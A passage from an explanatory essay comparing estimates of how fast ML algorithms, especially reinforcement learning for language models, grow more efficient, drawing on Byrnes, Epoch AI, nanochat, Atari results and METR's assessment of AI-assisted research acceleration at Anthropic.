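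Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, thinks core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer architecture and a correction to how developers balance model size against data. A tenfold improvement would be about 30% a year. Engineering improvements can save a lot more computing, but they are limited because a processor can't be more than 100% busy. They are also easy to count twice. If a company buys more chips and its use of them drops from 60% of capacity to 40%, its engineers might then get it back to 60%. The company could count this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, though an outsider would already have counted it as part of the growth in computing power.

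Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small program that trains a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for $73 instead of about $43,000. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9 times a year. The algorithms alone account for about 1.3 times a year.

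Epoch AI gives a higher figure in its newsletter. Its best guess is that the training computation needed for a given capability, including post-training, falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. But Epoch AI shares some of Byrnes's doubts, because at 10-fold a year DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and their designs don't differ enough to explain such a large gain.

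Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models. Some of the gain also came from growing computing budgets, because some older inventions help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM networks at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

| What improves | Gain per year |
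|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms for language models, according to Byrnes | 1.3 times |
| Samples needed on Atari | 1.6–2.3 times |
| Cost of matching GPT-2, without cheaper hardware | 1.9 times |
| Pretraining computation, Epoch AI's older estimate | 2.8 times |
| Amodei's estimate | About 4 times |
| All training computation, Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times (2–50) |

The higher figures include gains from better data, and some also include gains from better engineering. In RL, better data mostly means better practice problems and stronger base models. The Atari rate excludes both, because every system played the same games and nearly all started from random weights. It is therefore a better guide to progress in RL methods, while the higher figures are more relevant to the total cost of building a model with a given ability.

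### Research with help from AI

The researchers behind the game results had little or no help from AI, which is no longer true of researchers at the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

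According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models' scores on an index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain.

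METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, so other sources of progress must have sped up by a larger factor than progress overall. For example, if growing computation supplied half of the earlier progress and has continued at the same rate, everything else would have to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to RL. METR's assessment gives no separate figures for the stages of training, and faster progress could come from better practice problems or pretraining as well as from RL methods. Outsiders can't check because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

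If the whole acceleration did apply to RL methods and lasted three years, it would change the forecast considerably:

| Pace of research | Three-year gain, from a 24-month doubling time | Three-year gain, from a 13-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As in the past | 2.8 times | 6.8 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 4.3 times | 15 times |
| Twice as fast | 8 times | 46 times |

If research moves at twice its historical pace, even the slow end of the range gives a larger gain than Atari's average rate did. The pace of research therefore affects the forecast more than most of the differences between games and language models do. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

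### Why forecasts differ

Byrnes expects that once people start working on a machine-learning problem, they soon approach the best efficiency that the available data and hardware allow. The history of Atari partly supports this, since progress slowed after each burst of new ideas. ScaleRL also partly supports it, since removing any single technique hardly changed the performance ceiling. If he is right, RL on language models may be nearing the end of its easy gains. Ord expects slower progress for a different reason. Developers got much of the early improvement by multiplying a small RL budget many times over, and they can't keep doing so once RL takes up a large share of the total budget.

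Epoch AI is more optimistic because it thinks developers have only recently had a reason to make RL efficient, and because better and more varied practice problems can improve results without a new algorithm. But companies were already improving their practice problems during the years current trends cover, so further improvements may only sustain those trends.

The fastest forecasts depend on AI systems improving AI research, which then produces better AI systems. In the usual model, the outcome depends on how much software progress researchers get from additional effort. If this return is above a certain threshold, each round of improvement speeds up the next; otherwise the process fades. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Many of them assume that software improves only threefold a year, and a higher rate would make runaway progress more likely.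 But if the most important innovations show their value only in large training runs, a shortage of computing power could hold back even a very large number of automated researchers.

ScaleRL gives some idea of how tight that limit would be for RL. Researchers could predict the second half of a run from the first, which roughly halves the compute needed to test a stable method. But larger batches and longer responses looked worse early in training and better later, so researchers relying on very short experiments would have rejected two of the changes that raised the performance ceiling.
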